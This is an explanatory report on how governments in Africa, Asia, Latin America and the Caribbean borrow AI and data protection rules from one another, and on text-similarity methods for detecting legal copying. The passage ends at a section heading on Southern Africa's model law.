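# How governments of the Global South borrow AI and platform rules from one another

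## What does it mean for one government to borrow another's AI rules?

Regulatory borrowing means writing a rule using the text, structure or idea of a rule from elsewhere. The practice is old. Colonies inherited whole legal codes from Britain, France, Spain and Portugal, and in recent decades governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the former Soviet states have based much of their data protection and cybercrime law on texts written elsewhere. Many of the same governments are now drafting AI bills, often with few specialists and little time.

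In September 2025, for example, Namibia's minister of information and communication technology, Emma Theofelus, told parliament that the country was developing an AI act, and a director in her ministry said that a draft already existed. According to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2025), Theofelus also listed the texts behind the work: the Southern African Development Community's model laws on data protection, cybercrime and e-commerce, the African Union's AI strategy and its convention on cyber security and personal data, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. None of these is an AI statute, and only the convention binds Namibia. The country's data protection and cybercrime bills, which an AI act would normally rely on, were also unfinished. A year later the national research commission opened an AI institute. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) reported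 that the commission had organised the institute around gaps identified in the country's own assessment.

A ministry in this position can also borrow from a foreign statute. The obvious one is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads AI work for the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, describes it in *When the framework doesn't fit* as the model most nations look to first. Theofelus did not name it, though her drafters may well have read it. In her own region, the SADC Parliamentary Forum, which brings together the region's parliaments, was finalising a model law on AI in mid-2025 as a benchmark for national legislation, Nyeve reported in *Sadc PF finalises Model Law on AI*.

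A ministry can also pay a firm to draft its law. Malaysia did roughly this in early 2026. Under MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*, the winning firm would compare foreign laws, help prepare the bill and bring in a law firm for legal opinions. Bids closed on 14 April, and by late July The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026) reported that the bill would cover AI developers and deployers. Sometimes the client or the consultancy chooses the source text before drafting starts. The Commonwealth offered a contract of at most twelve weeks for a digital trade bill and a national policy, in line with its own 2025 model law. Aninver's *Legal Expert*, a job advert for work on the Republic of Congo's AI strategy, lists ensuring compliance with the GDPR among the duties, although this EU data protection law does not bind the Congolese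 state.

Governments usually receive UNESCO's recommendation through an assessment. In UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM)* (2026), a call for consultants to work on Zambia, the end product is a country report that identifies the institutional and regulatory changes needed. Malawi went through the same assessment. A UNESCO official there said the report was based on the recommendation, according to the Ministry of Education's *Malawi validates AI readiness report to guide adoption*, and Telecompaper's *Malawi drafts AI Bill* reports that the ICT minister wanted an AI bill in parliament before December. The assessment therefore gives a government a list of its legal gaps, as defined by UNESCO's recommendation.

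### Transplants, diffusion and soft law

Lawyers call a rule that moves from one legal system into another a legal transplant. The legal historian Alan Watson popularized the term in the 1970s, arguing that rules move easily even between societies with little in common. Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer, later replied that only the words move, because a rule gets its meaning from the judges, officials and habits around it. This disagreement has practical consequences for AI bills, because a country can copy a clause requiring human oversight of automated decisions word for word and have nobody responsible for checking that it is followed.

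Political scientists use a wider term, policy diffusion, for the process by which one government's choice changes the chance that others make the same choice, which can happen even if their rules share no wording. In *The EU's Digital Footprint*, a study of how European data rules reached Japan and Singapore, Zhang (2025) distinguishes three levels at which something can spread: ideas and norms, policy instruments, and precise institutional settings. In AI policy, the idea might be that systems should respect human dignity, the instrument a compulsory impact assessment, and the setting a named authority with a fixed power to fine. Zhang also grades the result by whether a country adopts what comes from abroad, adapts it, resists most of it or rejects it outright.

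A model law is a non-binding statute text that an international or regional body offers to national parliaments. The SADC Parliamentary Forum began work on a model law on constitutionalism with a two-day meeting in Johannesburg in April 2026, where members of parliament, jurists, civil society groups and development partners discussed its contents (Magadza, *SADC PF starts drafting governance model law*). That summer, the president of the Pan-African Parliament launched three model laws on other subjects and called them practical tools that respect each state's sovereignty, according to MyJoyOnline.

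Model laws are therefore a kind of soft law, which also includes strategies, guidelines and principles and creates no enforceable duty. Most international texts on AI are soft law. CTU (2026), a report for the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, classes the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention as binding. It classes the African Union's strategy, the Arab League's ethics charter, the Southeast Asian guide and the OECD's principles as strategic, declaratory or voluntary. Soft law can later lead to binding law, and CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem* traces Kenya's move from a national strategy towards legislation.

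The same Caribbean report complained that CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, was the only comparable bloc with no collective AI instrument. It based this complaint on what the other blocs had adopted and made no claim about results. By 18 June 2026, CARICOM's ministers had endorsed a policy roadmap, according to a workshop statement published by CPA UK, the British branch of a Commonwealth parliamentary association.

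### Why governments follow one another

Political scientists would call that an appeal to emulation, one of four standard causes of diffusion. Emulation means adopting a rule because others have it, without waiting for its results. Learning means adopting a rule after looking at how it worked elsewhere. Competition means acting to avoid losing investment, trade or standing to a rival. The fourth cause is outside influence, through rewards such as aid or market access, or pressure such as sanctions or trade restrictions.

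The expected pattern differs by cause. The entries below are tendencies that follow from the definitions, and real cases may differ.

| Cause | Timing | Wording | Later enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Late, once the source country has results | Selective; drafters drop what failed or does not fit | Fairly strong, since the government wanted the effects |
| Emulation | In a cluster, soon after admired or neighbouring states act | Close to the source, including parts with no local use | Weak, since having the law was the point |
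| Competition | Soon after a rival moves | Close on the points that investors compare, free elsewhere | Strong where business is watching, patchy otherwise |
| Pressure or reward | Near an outside deadline, such as a loan or trade review | Close on the points that the outsider checks | Lasts about as long as the checking |

For the case studies, Zhang looks for more direct signs. References to foreign models in policy debates and government-funded comparative studies count as signs of learning, and copying a foreign text without adapting it counts as a sign of emulation. Although the source was the same for both countries, the main cause was competition in Singapore, where European influence stayed fairly weak, and socialisation in Japan. Zhang adds socialisation to the usual four causes, and uses it to mean that officials absorb a norm through long contact with its promoters.

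These signs are weaker evidence of learning for AI laws than they look. Vietnam's AI law, which came into effect on 1 March 2026, drew on the EU's act. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) reports that an official at a state digital technology institute called the law safer than South Korea's framework and said it promoted development as Japan's did. This counts as learning by Zhang's indicators, but Vietnam's National Assembly passed the law in December 2025, before South Korea's had taken effect, so the Vietnamese could compare the laws' texts but not their results.

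The EU's AI Act poses the same problem on a larger scale. Its core is a set of duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI that the law treats more strictly because of where people use it, such as in hiring or policing. In May 2026, as Deasey-Weinstein notes, the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to postpone those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. A government that copied the duties by 2026 could not have first seen how they worked in practice, so its copying was not learning in the strict sense.

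Copying also saves work, a reason the four causes leave out. A consultant with twelve weeks may keep a foreign clause word for word without thinking about prestige or rivals. Orlowski (2026), in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #5*, presents this as an advantage for Laos, which ranks 125th of 172 countries on one index of government AI readiness. Orlowski argues that ready-made regional texts reduce the policy burden on a country short of skills. That seems right, so close wording alone is poor evidence of emulation.

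### The two forms of the Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. This spread happens in two ways, which people often treat as one.

European rules can spread through companies without any parliament outside Europe acting. A firm that sells in many countries may find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than to maintain several versions, so it applies the European rule everywhere. Microsoft did this in 2018, when it extended the main GDPR rights to consumers worldwide. But the effect depends on separate treatment for Europe being expensive, and for AI services it is often cheap. In 2024, for example, Apple and Meta both held AI features back from the EU, citing European rules.

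The other way EU rules spread is through legislatures, which copy them into national law. Bradford argues that the companies help bring this about, because a firm that already pays to comply with European rules has reason to want its domestic competitors to pay too. Market access can also motivate a government directly. Zhang cites New Zealand, which largely adopted the EU's model for wine regulation to keep access to the European market.

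If a foreign company applies European safeguards worldwide, Namibian users get some protection, but they have no right to it and the company can withdraw it. If Namibia's parliament copies the European statute, users have a right under Namibian law and local start-ups have to comply, but the foreign company may change nothing unless somebody enforces the law. Evidence that companies apply European rules abroad is not evidence that governments have copied them, or vice versa.

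The phrase also doesn't explain why a legislature copied a rule, since trade, prestige and convenience can all lead it to adopt the same European paragraph. Zhang cites Corning, who studied privacy reforms in four Southeast Asian countries and found that the "Brussels Effect" account leaves out the local politics and institutions that decide what a country takes and how it carries it out. A country may also have copied a Brussels clause from a neighbour's statute, with no European involved in that step.

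### Three routes between non-Western states

South–South borrowing occurs when one non-Western state borrows regulations from another. The text of a regulation, or the idea behind it, can take three routes.

Through a regional model law, one text reaches many parliaments at once. The SADC texts on Theofelus's list are examples, but calling them "regional" can mislead. They came out of a project of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, with European money, so the name of a regional body on the cover is weak evidence of who wrote the clauses.

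In direct copying, a ministry or the firm it hires takes passages from another country's statute without going through an intermediary. This should leave the clearest traces, in shared phrases and sometimes shared mistakes, but drafters need access to the source. Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters and notes that Caribbean laws are not readily available online. A drafter in the region may therefore be unable to find a neighbour's act, even though the EU's takes seconds to find. Because AI drafting tools rely on online material, they could make drafters even more likely to borrow from Europe.

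Diplomacy that includes training spreads ideas, contacts and habits more than wording. AI Singapore, a research programme, held a roundtable in Vientiane with the Lao technology ministry in October 2025. Orlowski, who works for AI Singapore, recommends in an account of the event that Laos adopt and adapt the AI guide of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and form partnerships with institutions such as AI Singapore. Vietnam presented its experience with AI in lawmaking at the 2026 ASEAN Law Forum in Hanoi, the Vientiane Times reported. Deasey-Weinstein has built a similar personal network that runs from Singapore to Malta and the Isle of Man. This influence is hard to prove because a drafter who picks up an approach at a workshop may express it in entirely new wording.

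The routes also join up. Diplomats negotiate a model law, a consultant turns it into a bill, and the next country copies the bill.

### Which countries count as the Global South

The term "Global South" is contested because it covers very different countries. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) reject the idea of a single bloc. They argue that India and Brazil can use their markets and diplomatic weight to shape rules, while many small island states depend heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. They sort countries into four types: most of the African Union puts development first, ASEAN balances outside rules, India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek autonomy, and Pacific and Caribbean states work mainly through outside frameworks. These types are still coarse, since Singapore and Laos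 fall into the same one even though Singapore runs workshops that Laos attends. China is also hard to place, because its government says it belongs to the Global South while many others see it as a great power.

In this report, "the Global South" loosely means the states of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Pacific and most of Asia. The term doesn't imply that they share a level of wealth or a position on AI. Russia, Belarus and Singapore matter as sources of rules, whether or not they count as part of the Global South.

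### Why borrowing matters for AI safety

Borrowing lets a small number of drafters write rules for a large number of people. According to a UN count that Deasey-Weinstein cites, 118 countries take part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, yet many of them will end up with laws whose wording comes from such circles. If a template contains a good clause, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents, a single negotiation could put it before all sixteen SADC states. Omissions spread just as easily. If a template regulates AI only by its place of use and omits testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, every country that copies it inherits the same gap, and a developer who finds the gap in one country can expect it in the others. Correcting a law is also slower than copying it. The EU can postpone or amend its own act, but other countries' versions stay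 the same until each parliament changes them.

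## How can copying between laws be detected and measured?

Researchers usually start by measuring how much wording two laws share, expressed as a text distance from 0 (the same words) to 1 (no words in common). Laws suit this measurement better than most writing does. *Text-as-Data Analysis of Preferential Trade Agreements* (Alschner, Seiermann and Skougarevskiy, 2017) explains that lawyers prefer formulas that others have already tried, so they rarely change wording for style alone.

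### Jaccard and cosine distance

Jaccard distance compares the sets of different words that two texts contain. If X is the set for one text and Y the set for the other, the formula is

1 − |X∩Y|/|X∪Y|

where |X∩Y| is the number of words that appear in both texts and |X∪Y| is the number that appear in at least one.

Suppose one country's data protection law contains the clause "the controller shall notify the authority within 72 hours", and another country's law has the same clause with "commission" in place of "authority". Each clause has eight different words, because "the" appears twice. The clauses share seven words and contain nine different words in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 7/9, or about 0.22.

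Cosine distance also takes account of how often each word occurs. A researcher turns each text into a list of counts, with one place for every word that appears in either text. If A and B are the two lists, the formula is

1 − (A·B)/(|A||B|)

Multiplying the two counts for each word and adding up the results gives A·B. Squaring each count in the list, adding up the squares and taking the square root gives |A|. In the example, "the" contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to A·B and the six other shared words contribute 1 each, which makes 10. Both |A| and |B| are the square root of 11. The distance is therefore 1 − 10/11, or 0.09.

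Changing one word matters less here because the repeated "the" reduces the distance between the clauses. The effect is larger in a whole statute. Data protection laws repeat words such as "the", "data" and "person" hundreds of times, and any two of these laws will use them in similar proportions even if neither drafter saw the other's work. A cosine distance of 0.3 is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a Jaccard distance of 0.3.

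The Jaccard distance also depends on the unit of comparison. If the researcher compares two-word sequences instead of single words, each clause has eight, and the new word changes two of them ("the authority" and "authority within"). The clauses then share six of ten distinct sequences, so the distance rises to 0.40. With four-word sequences, the same one-word change produces a distance of 0.80.

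Longer word sequences catch differences that single words miss, but they also make trivial edits look large. Nawaro and Słok-Wódkowska (2023), in *Validation of automated (dis)similarity in legal texts*, discuss the sentence "He is guilty and must not be acquitted" and a second version that reverses the verdict by moving "not" in front of "guilty". The distance between the two versions is 0 when measured by single words, because the words are the same, and 1 when measured by four-word sequences, because they share none. The EU's agreements with Croatia and Serbia have nearly the same article on workers, with "nationals of Serbia" where the older text has "Croatian nationals". Changes of this kind are enough to reduce the similarity to about 50% when the unit is six words.

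None of these numbers measures how much a change matters legally. Replacing "shall" with "may" in the 72-hour clause gives the same distances as renaming the regulator (0.22, 0.09 and 0.40), but it removes the company's duty to notify anyone.

### What counts as a close match

A similarity score for two laws means little without other scores to compare it with. IISD's *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com* (2016) makes the same point about investment treaties, adding that scores across many pairs can show which countries write the rules and which accept them.

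One remedy is to test the scores against the judgement of lawyers. Nawaro and Słok-Wódkowska did this with 56 pairs of articles from trade agreements, many of them chosen because they were close in wording but different in meaning, or the reverse. To pass, a method had to agree with the experts on whether two articles were the same rule and trace them to a source that an expert found plausible. Jaccard similarity on five-character pieces of text, one of the simplest methods, performed best. With a threshold of 30% overlap (a distance of 0.70), it got 45 pairs right. That score probably overstates its accuracy, since they tried thousands of settings on the same 56 pairs. For cosine similarity, the settings that did nearly as well had distance thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7, depending on the unit of text.

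The other remedy is to measure pairs of laws whose history is already known. McNicholas, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, and Crum, of the Oxford Internet Institute, did this in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (2024) before comparing data protection laws from around the world. They presented the work as slides in October 2024 and do not seem to have written a paper, so it is hard to check how they prepared the texts. Their benchmarks are still the most useful ones for this subject.

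| Pair of texts | Known relationship | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Statute of Anne (1710) and itself | Identical | 0 | 0 |
| India's Companies Act 1956 and the UK's of 1948 | Copying | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code (2001) and the UK's (2000) | Influence | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| US Copyright Act 1790 and the Statute of Anne | Influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
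| Article 195 of Italy's criminal procedure code and US evidence rules 801–804 (both 1988) | Influence | 0.921 | 0.710 |
| US tax rule for charities and sections 52–54 of Germany's Fiscal Code | None | 0.926 | 0.795 |

The Indian act is a known copy, yet its Jaccard distance is above 0.5. The Italian article has a documented American influence, but its distance is higher still, within 0.005 of the score for the unrelated tax rules. A low distance is therefore decent evidence that two texts are connected, but a high one doesn't rule out influence.

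### How alike are data protection laws?

McNicholas and Crum count two laws as similar if the Jaccard distance between them is below 0.69 or, in a separate count, if the cosine distance is below 0.2. Between data protection laws, the average Jaccard distance is 0.752 and the average cosine distance is 0.386. By both measures, the average pair is slightly closer than the US Copyright Act is to the Statute of Anne. Some of that closeness must come from the shared subject, as any two laws on personal data need words like "processing" and "consent".

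The share of similar pairs is 14.06% by Jaccard similarity and 1.39% by cosine similarity. In a set of 100 laws, which has 4,950 pairs, that would mean about 700 similar pairs or about 70. Someone could use the same slides on the same laws to argue that copying in data protection law is common (one pair in seven) or rare (one in 72), so neither figure deserves much trust on its own.

Part of the gap between the two percentages probably arises because a pair of laws has to be much closer to count as similar by cosine than by Jaccard. In the table of benchmarks, both cut-offs fall between the Singaporean code and the US Copyright Act, but the Jaccard cut-off is more than two-fifths of the way from the code to the Act, and the cosine cut-off only about one-seventh. A looser cosine cut-off would narrow the gap, but working out by how much would require the full list of scores.

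Even the ranking of fields depends on the measure. For comparison, the slides include 20 gaming compacts, which are agreements between US states and Native American tribes over casinos. By Jaccard, 12.6% of compact pairs are similar, and the share for data protection laws is slightly higher. By cosine, 7.4% of compact pairs are similar, and the share for data protection laws is far lower.

Claims about change over time are safer, because a bias in the measure affects early and late laws alike. McNicholas and Crum report that the texts are becoming more similar as more jurisdictions adopt a simplified EU-style template, and that more rules are now nearly direct copies than ever before. But the number of near-copies can hardly fall when countries keep passing laws and few repeal them, so the share of near-copies would be the better test.

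Their most important finding for South–South borrowing is that regional grouping seems more prevalent than direct copying of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and the GDPR. They illustrate this with the grounds on which a company may lawfully process personal data. Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados both allow processing to administer justice or to carry out a function assigned by law. In the comparison, Zambia and Zimbabwe have neither ground and refer to the public interest instead.

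Other clauses, such as those on impact assessments, fit the pattern less well. Barbados requires an assessment when new technology is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, while Trinidad and Tobago requires one for certain projects of public bodies. Zambia has three triggers, including large-scale processing of sensitive data, and Zimbabwe has no such requirement. The rules in Barbados and Zambia follow the GDPR's wording, so on this point each country is closer to the GDPR than to its neighbour. Laws can therefore cluster by region in the overall scores even when some of their clauses came directly from Europe.

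In their slides, McNicholas and Crum also argue, mainly from timing, that many of these laws result from emulation rather than learning. In the four most similar pairs of data protection laws, the average gap between the two laws is 3.5 years. The equivalent gap is about 8.5 years for gaming compacts, and 28 or 38.5 years, depending on the measure, for ten bills of rights with a shared legal origin. They also count "stasis periods", apparently stretches in which nobody adopted a new law, which take up 13.5% of the time for data protection and 75.7% for gaming compacts. Governments that were learning from earlier laws would presumably wait to see the results, which would leave longer gaps.

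This is suggestive, but it rests on only four pairs. Data protection laws are also recent, while bills of rights span a much longer period, so even two data protection laws picked at random would tend to be close in date. Each gap should be compared with the average gap between all pairs in the same field. 3.5 years is also enough time to notice that a regulator has no staff or that companies ignore a registration duty. The short gaps could also come from a consultant reusing a recent draft, or from two parliaments working from the same model law.

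Scores for whole laws can also miss partial copying, since a country may copy one chapter and write the rest itself. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference study of more than 600 bills, found that copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions. An average over a whole bill would hide that pattern, so a study of AI laws should compare them clause by clause.

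### Direction and common ancestors

The distance between two texts is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which was copied from the other. Researchers normally assume that the later text borrowed from the earlier one. In *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions*, Rockmore, Fang and colleagues (2017) built a family tree of 591 constitutions by linking each one to the most similar earlier text. A second model allowed several parents, and the average constitution had about nine. The researchers note that such links are consistent with influence but do not show how the influence spread. For recent laws, enactment dates can mislead, because a bill can circulate for years before a parliament passes it, and a neighbour may copy the draft and enact it first.

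Copies of copies are also hard to detect. Nawaro and Słok-Wódkowska give an example with a similarity threshold of 70%. "Humans shall be equal in dignity and rights" is 75% similar to "humans shall be equal in dignity", which is 71% similar to "dignity of humans shall be equal". The first and last versions are only 56% similar, so their algorithm classifies the last one as original. If five governments each edit the previous country's law a little, the fifth law may seem unrelated to the first.

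The hardest problem is ruling out a common ancestor, an older text from which two similar laws both descend. If Kenya's and Ghana's laws resemble each other, one may have copied the other, or each may have independently copied a European or British statute. The distance between the two laws can be the same in both cases. For example, Britain's Data Protection Act of 1998 also listed the grounds in the Caribbean clauses above, the administration of justice and functions conferred by law. Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados could each have taken them from the British act, and their similarity would then reflect a shared legal past more than borrowing within the region.

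The original source of a clause can also be missing from the data. Nawaro and Słok-Wódkowska searched for the origins of trade clauses only in regional trade agreements. This excluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the global treaty that clearly inspired some of the clauses, so their method could only trace those clauses to a later agreement. Some of the methods they tested also produced absurd matches. One traced a clause on open government data in the current North American trade agreement to an unrelated article in Yaoundé I, a 1963 convention between the European Economic Community and African states.

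Researchers can reduce this risk by including the likely source texts in the comparison. ACLU (2026), for example, compared US bills directly with two model bills, one from the software company Workday and one from a civil rights group. But this only helps if researchers also examine where the later texts differ from the likely source texts.

Suppose the ancestor of the 72-hour clause uses the word "authority", and a first country changes it to "commission" but keeps the 72 hours. A second country then enacts "the controller shall notify the commission within 96 hours". The second country's clause has a Jaccard distance of 0.22 from the first country's clause and 0.40 from the ancestor, because it keeps the first country's change. Two countries could choose one common word like "commission" by chance. Ten shared departures from the ancestor, some of them odd, would be strong evidence that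 the second country worked from the first country's law or from another text with the same changes.

Laws may also have similar wording without any copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, a 2026 study of the public lists in which governments disclose their AI systems, warns that similarity can arise because officials face the same administrative problems or have few established terms for describing AI. The same applies to AI bills, since there are not many ways to write that a person must be told when they are talking to a machine.

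### Tracing a restriction from law to law

*Democratic Diffusion or Autocratic Learning?*, a paper by Selvik for a 2025 political science conference, examines all of Africa's right-to-information laws, which let people request government documents. Selvik first measured how much text the laws share, to find copying. Selvik then looked for places where lawmakers had turned a democratic law against its purpose, for instance by inserting restrictive provisions or manipulating the wording, and for later laws that adopted the same changes.

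Selvik found that both autocracies and democracies pass on such changes. This can happen even while a democratic model is spreading, so a country may join the worldwide movement for open government by passing a law whose restrictions it took from a neighbour. A researcher who counted adoptions would record that law as a success for transparency.

Searching for restrictions also helps with the common-ancestor problem, because an international template that lacks a restriction cannot explain why two African laws share it. Selvik's abstract gives no similarity scores or number of cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The term "learning" is also slightly too strong. A shared restriction shows that drafters kept a clause, but learning in the strict sense would require that they had seen the clause keep documents secret elsewhere.

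Politicians may also devise a restriction themselves instead of copying it from abroad. *The Politics of Liberal Rights in Africa*, Selvik's doctoral thesis, includes two articles on how politicians and campaigners dealt with each other over Ghana's 2019 information act. Such local histories can show whether a clause came from a foreign text or a domestic dispute.

### Translations and ideas in new words

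Jaccard distance fails almost completely when two laws are in different languages. Translating everything into English first makes the comparison possible, but one translator may write "controller" where another writes "responsible person", so the distance partly reflects the translators' word choices. Using the same translation software for every law can instead make the laws look more alike than they are, because the software may use one stock phrase for several different originals.

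Newer methods compare meaning. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then measure the cosine distance between the lists. Kawintiranon and Liu (2021) tried this on laws resembling the GDPR in *Towards Automatic Comparison of Data Privacy Documents* and found that it beat their other methods on a small set of passages they had labelled by hand. *Bridging National and International Legal Data*, a Japanese project from 2026, uses a multilingual model to search the Korean and French civil codes for articles that match each article of Japan's, and treats the results as candidates for further checking.

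Embeddings detect borrowed ideas better than wording comparisons do, because they are designed to compare meaning and can match a clause even after a drafter has rewritten every sentence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a 2026 analysis of 91 AI policy documents, relies on the same property to compare policy aims across documents with different vocabularies. But a match in meaning is weaker evidence of copying than a match in wording, because two drafters are unlikely to choose the same words independently. If two governments both decide that hospitals should test AI before using it, a good embedding will place their clauses close together even if neither drafter had read the other's law.

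Researchers can instead read the laws and code their features by hand. Berliner (2013), in *Follow your Neighbor?*, used expert ratings of freedom of information laws on 61 features, such as exemptions, appeals and penalties. India's and Mexico's laws have the same rating on 37 of these, which gives a similarity of 60.7 out of 100. Berliner compared 4,096 pairs, each matching a new law with an older one that could have influenced it. Laws from the same region were on average 4.4 points more alike, nearly half a standard deviation. A shared colonial history added 2.8 points and a shared language 1.8, in separate models that also controlled for region.

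The regional effect remained after Berliner controlled for similar political and regulatory institutions, which makes it less likely that neighbours simply had the same needs. It also agrees with the regional grouping found in data protection laws by a completely different method. Countries that received foreign aid had laws that resembled their donors' laws less than they resembled those of other countries, which counts against donor pressure as the explanation. But a regional model law, or a campaign group that lobbied several governments at once, could also produce a regional effect in coded features.

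Coding laws by their features can detect copying only if enough features are coded. Nieuwesteeg's *Quantifying Key Characteristics of 71 Data Protection Laws* codes six, including whether a law sets up a data protection authority and whether companies must report data breaches. These six are useful for comparing how strict the laws are, but they are too few to test for copying. Six yes-or-no features allow only 64 combinations, so some of the 71 laws would match exactly even if nobody had copied anything.

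### Evidence from drafters and parliaments

A shared mistake is often the best textual evidence of copying. Two drafters may independently write the same sensible sentence, but they are unlikely to make the same wrong cross-reference. A mistake can also show which law was copied from which. For example, a bill might refer to "the order under section 14" when its own section 14 is about something else. If section 14 of a neighbour's act does provide for that order, the bill's drafters probably worked from that act. But two countries may also have inherited an error from the same model law, as drafting errors in the ITU's cybercrime texts illustrate.

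Shared structure can also be evidence of copying. Berliner cites Angola's 2002 law on access to administrative documents, which largely copies Portugal's 1993 law of the same name, including the order of particular articles, definitions and even requirements for members of the oversight commission. Language narrowed the choice of sources here. Campaigners in Africa said that the other Portuguese-speaking countries on the continent had been slow to pass such laws because they lacked models by native speakers, and they welcomed Brazil's 2011 law as a new model.

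Drafters' careers and contracts can show how wording from one country's law reached another's. Ecuador hired Mexican consultants to help draft its 2004 information law, which makes Mexican influence plausible even without comparing the texts. Such records can also suggest that similar laws did not result from borrowing between governments. If the same consultant drafted two countries' bills, the consultant may have reused material from their own files without either ministry having read the other's law.

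Governments sometimes name their sources in the notes that accompany a bill. The rationale for a 2008 draft information law in Belarus listed 16 countries whose legislation its drafters had analysed, from the United States to Uzbekistan. Such a long list shows wide reading but hardly identifies a model. An official from the Cayman Islands was more specific, telling a conference in 2008 that the islands had picked relevant sections from the laws of Jamaica, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Florida. A researcher can check that statement section by section. Governments also have reasons to name respectable sources and leave out awkward ones, so a country's absence from the list is weak evidence that its law was not used.

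Parliamentary records also show what legislators said and whom they met. Guatemalan legislators described Mexico's transparency movement as a model for the law they passed in 2008. Members of a Nigerian parliamentary committee travelled to the United States and Britain to study information laws while considering a bill from 2000. Nigeria did not pass its law until 2011, and by then the drafters had many more foreign laws to choose from.

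## What did the spread of data protection laws show?

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, with an average of 5.4 more joining them each year since 2020 (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has surveyed these laws since 2011, when he counted 76 countries (Swift, 2023, *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*). The rise from 76 to 172 works out to nearly seven countries a year, which is more than Greenleaf's averages for the period, so his first survey probably missed some laws.

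Other lists are shorter than Greenleaf's. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counted 144 countries after a batch of new laws in late 2024 (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). Greenleaf's list has included territories such as the Cayman Islands, and laws that cover only companies or only public bodies, which probably explains much of the gap. On Greenleaf's count, few countries still lack a data protection law. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

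### How Greenleaf measures European influence

Greenleaf checks which principles a law contains, whereas text-distance studies compare wording. The OECD's privacy guidelines and Convention 108, both from the early 1980s, share nine basic elements, such as limits on collecting data and people's right to see and correct their own data. Greenleaf treats these nine as the definition of a data privacy law. Convention 108 is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join it. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 contained ten further principles, including a list of legal grounds for processing data, a right to object, an independent regulator, and limits on sending data to countries without adequate protection. Greenleaf scores a law by how many of these ten it includes.

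Greenleaf (2018) reported in *Convention 108 and Convention 108+* that the 75 laws from outside Europe scored at least seven on average in 2018. The twenty largest economies among these countries had averaged six a year earlier, so the countries with the most bargaining power had copied slightly less. Cottier and Greenleaf (2022) extended the method to 38 features and 35 African laws in the slide set *Data Protection*. They added a third generation of principles from the GDPR and the modernised Convention 108 of 2018 (108+).

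The score measures how closely a law resembles European law, not where it was borrowed from. A Congolese law copied from Senegal's would score the same as one copied from the directive. Some rules labelled "European" also originated elsewhere. Cottier and Greenleaf trace the duty to report data breaches to a Californian law of 2003, from which it passed into the early drafts of the GDPR and then into the SADC model law. The method also misses anything a country adds, such as exemptions for its security services.

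### West Africa's binding act

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted its Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection in 2010. The act binds member states and requires them to set up a regulator. In *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws*, Greenleaf and Cottier (2020) found that eleven of the fifteen members had legislation in line with the act by 2020. But Cape Verde, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Benin had passed their first laws before 2010, so the act could have prompted at most seven of the eleven. The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Sierra Leone still had no law in 2022. In *RECs*, a comparison of Africa's regional texts, King'ori (2024) describes the act as mandatory in theory but comments that ECOWAS has struggled to enforce it.

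The ECOWAS act itself drew partly on the law of a member state, Senegal. Cottier and Greenleaf trace a line of influence from France's 1978 data protection law and the EU directive to Senegal's 2008 law, then to the ECOWAS act, and from there to the African Union's 2014 convention.

Senegal's wording also spread to other countries. Article 28 of its law allows organisations to link data files only if doing so doesn't discriminate against people or reduce their rights, freedoms and guarantees. Cottier and Greenleaf found the same sentence in the laws of Mauritania, Benin, Guinea, the Republic of Congo, Burkina Faso, Gabon and Algeria. A shared language seems to have mattered more than membership of ECOWAS, since all seven countries publish their laws in French but only three belonged to the bloc.

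Neither the EU directive nor the GDPR, the two most obvious sources, contains this sentence. Portugal's 1998 data protection law has a very similar rule on linking files, and "rights, freedoms and guarantees" is a set phrase in the Portuguese constitution. The clause may well have originated in Portugal, but the identical French wording suggests that the seven countries took it from Senegal or from one another.

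### Southern Africa's model law and the Malabo Convention

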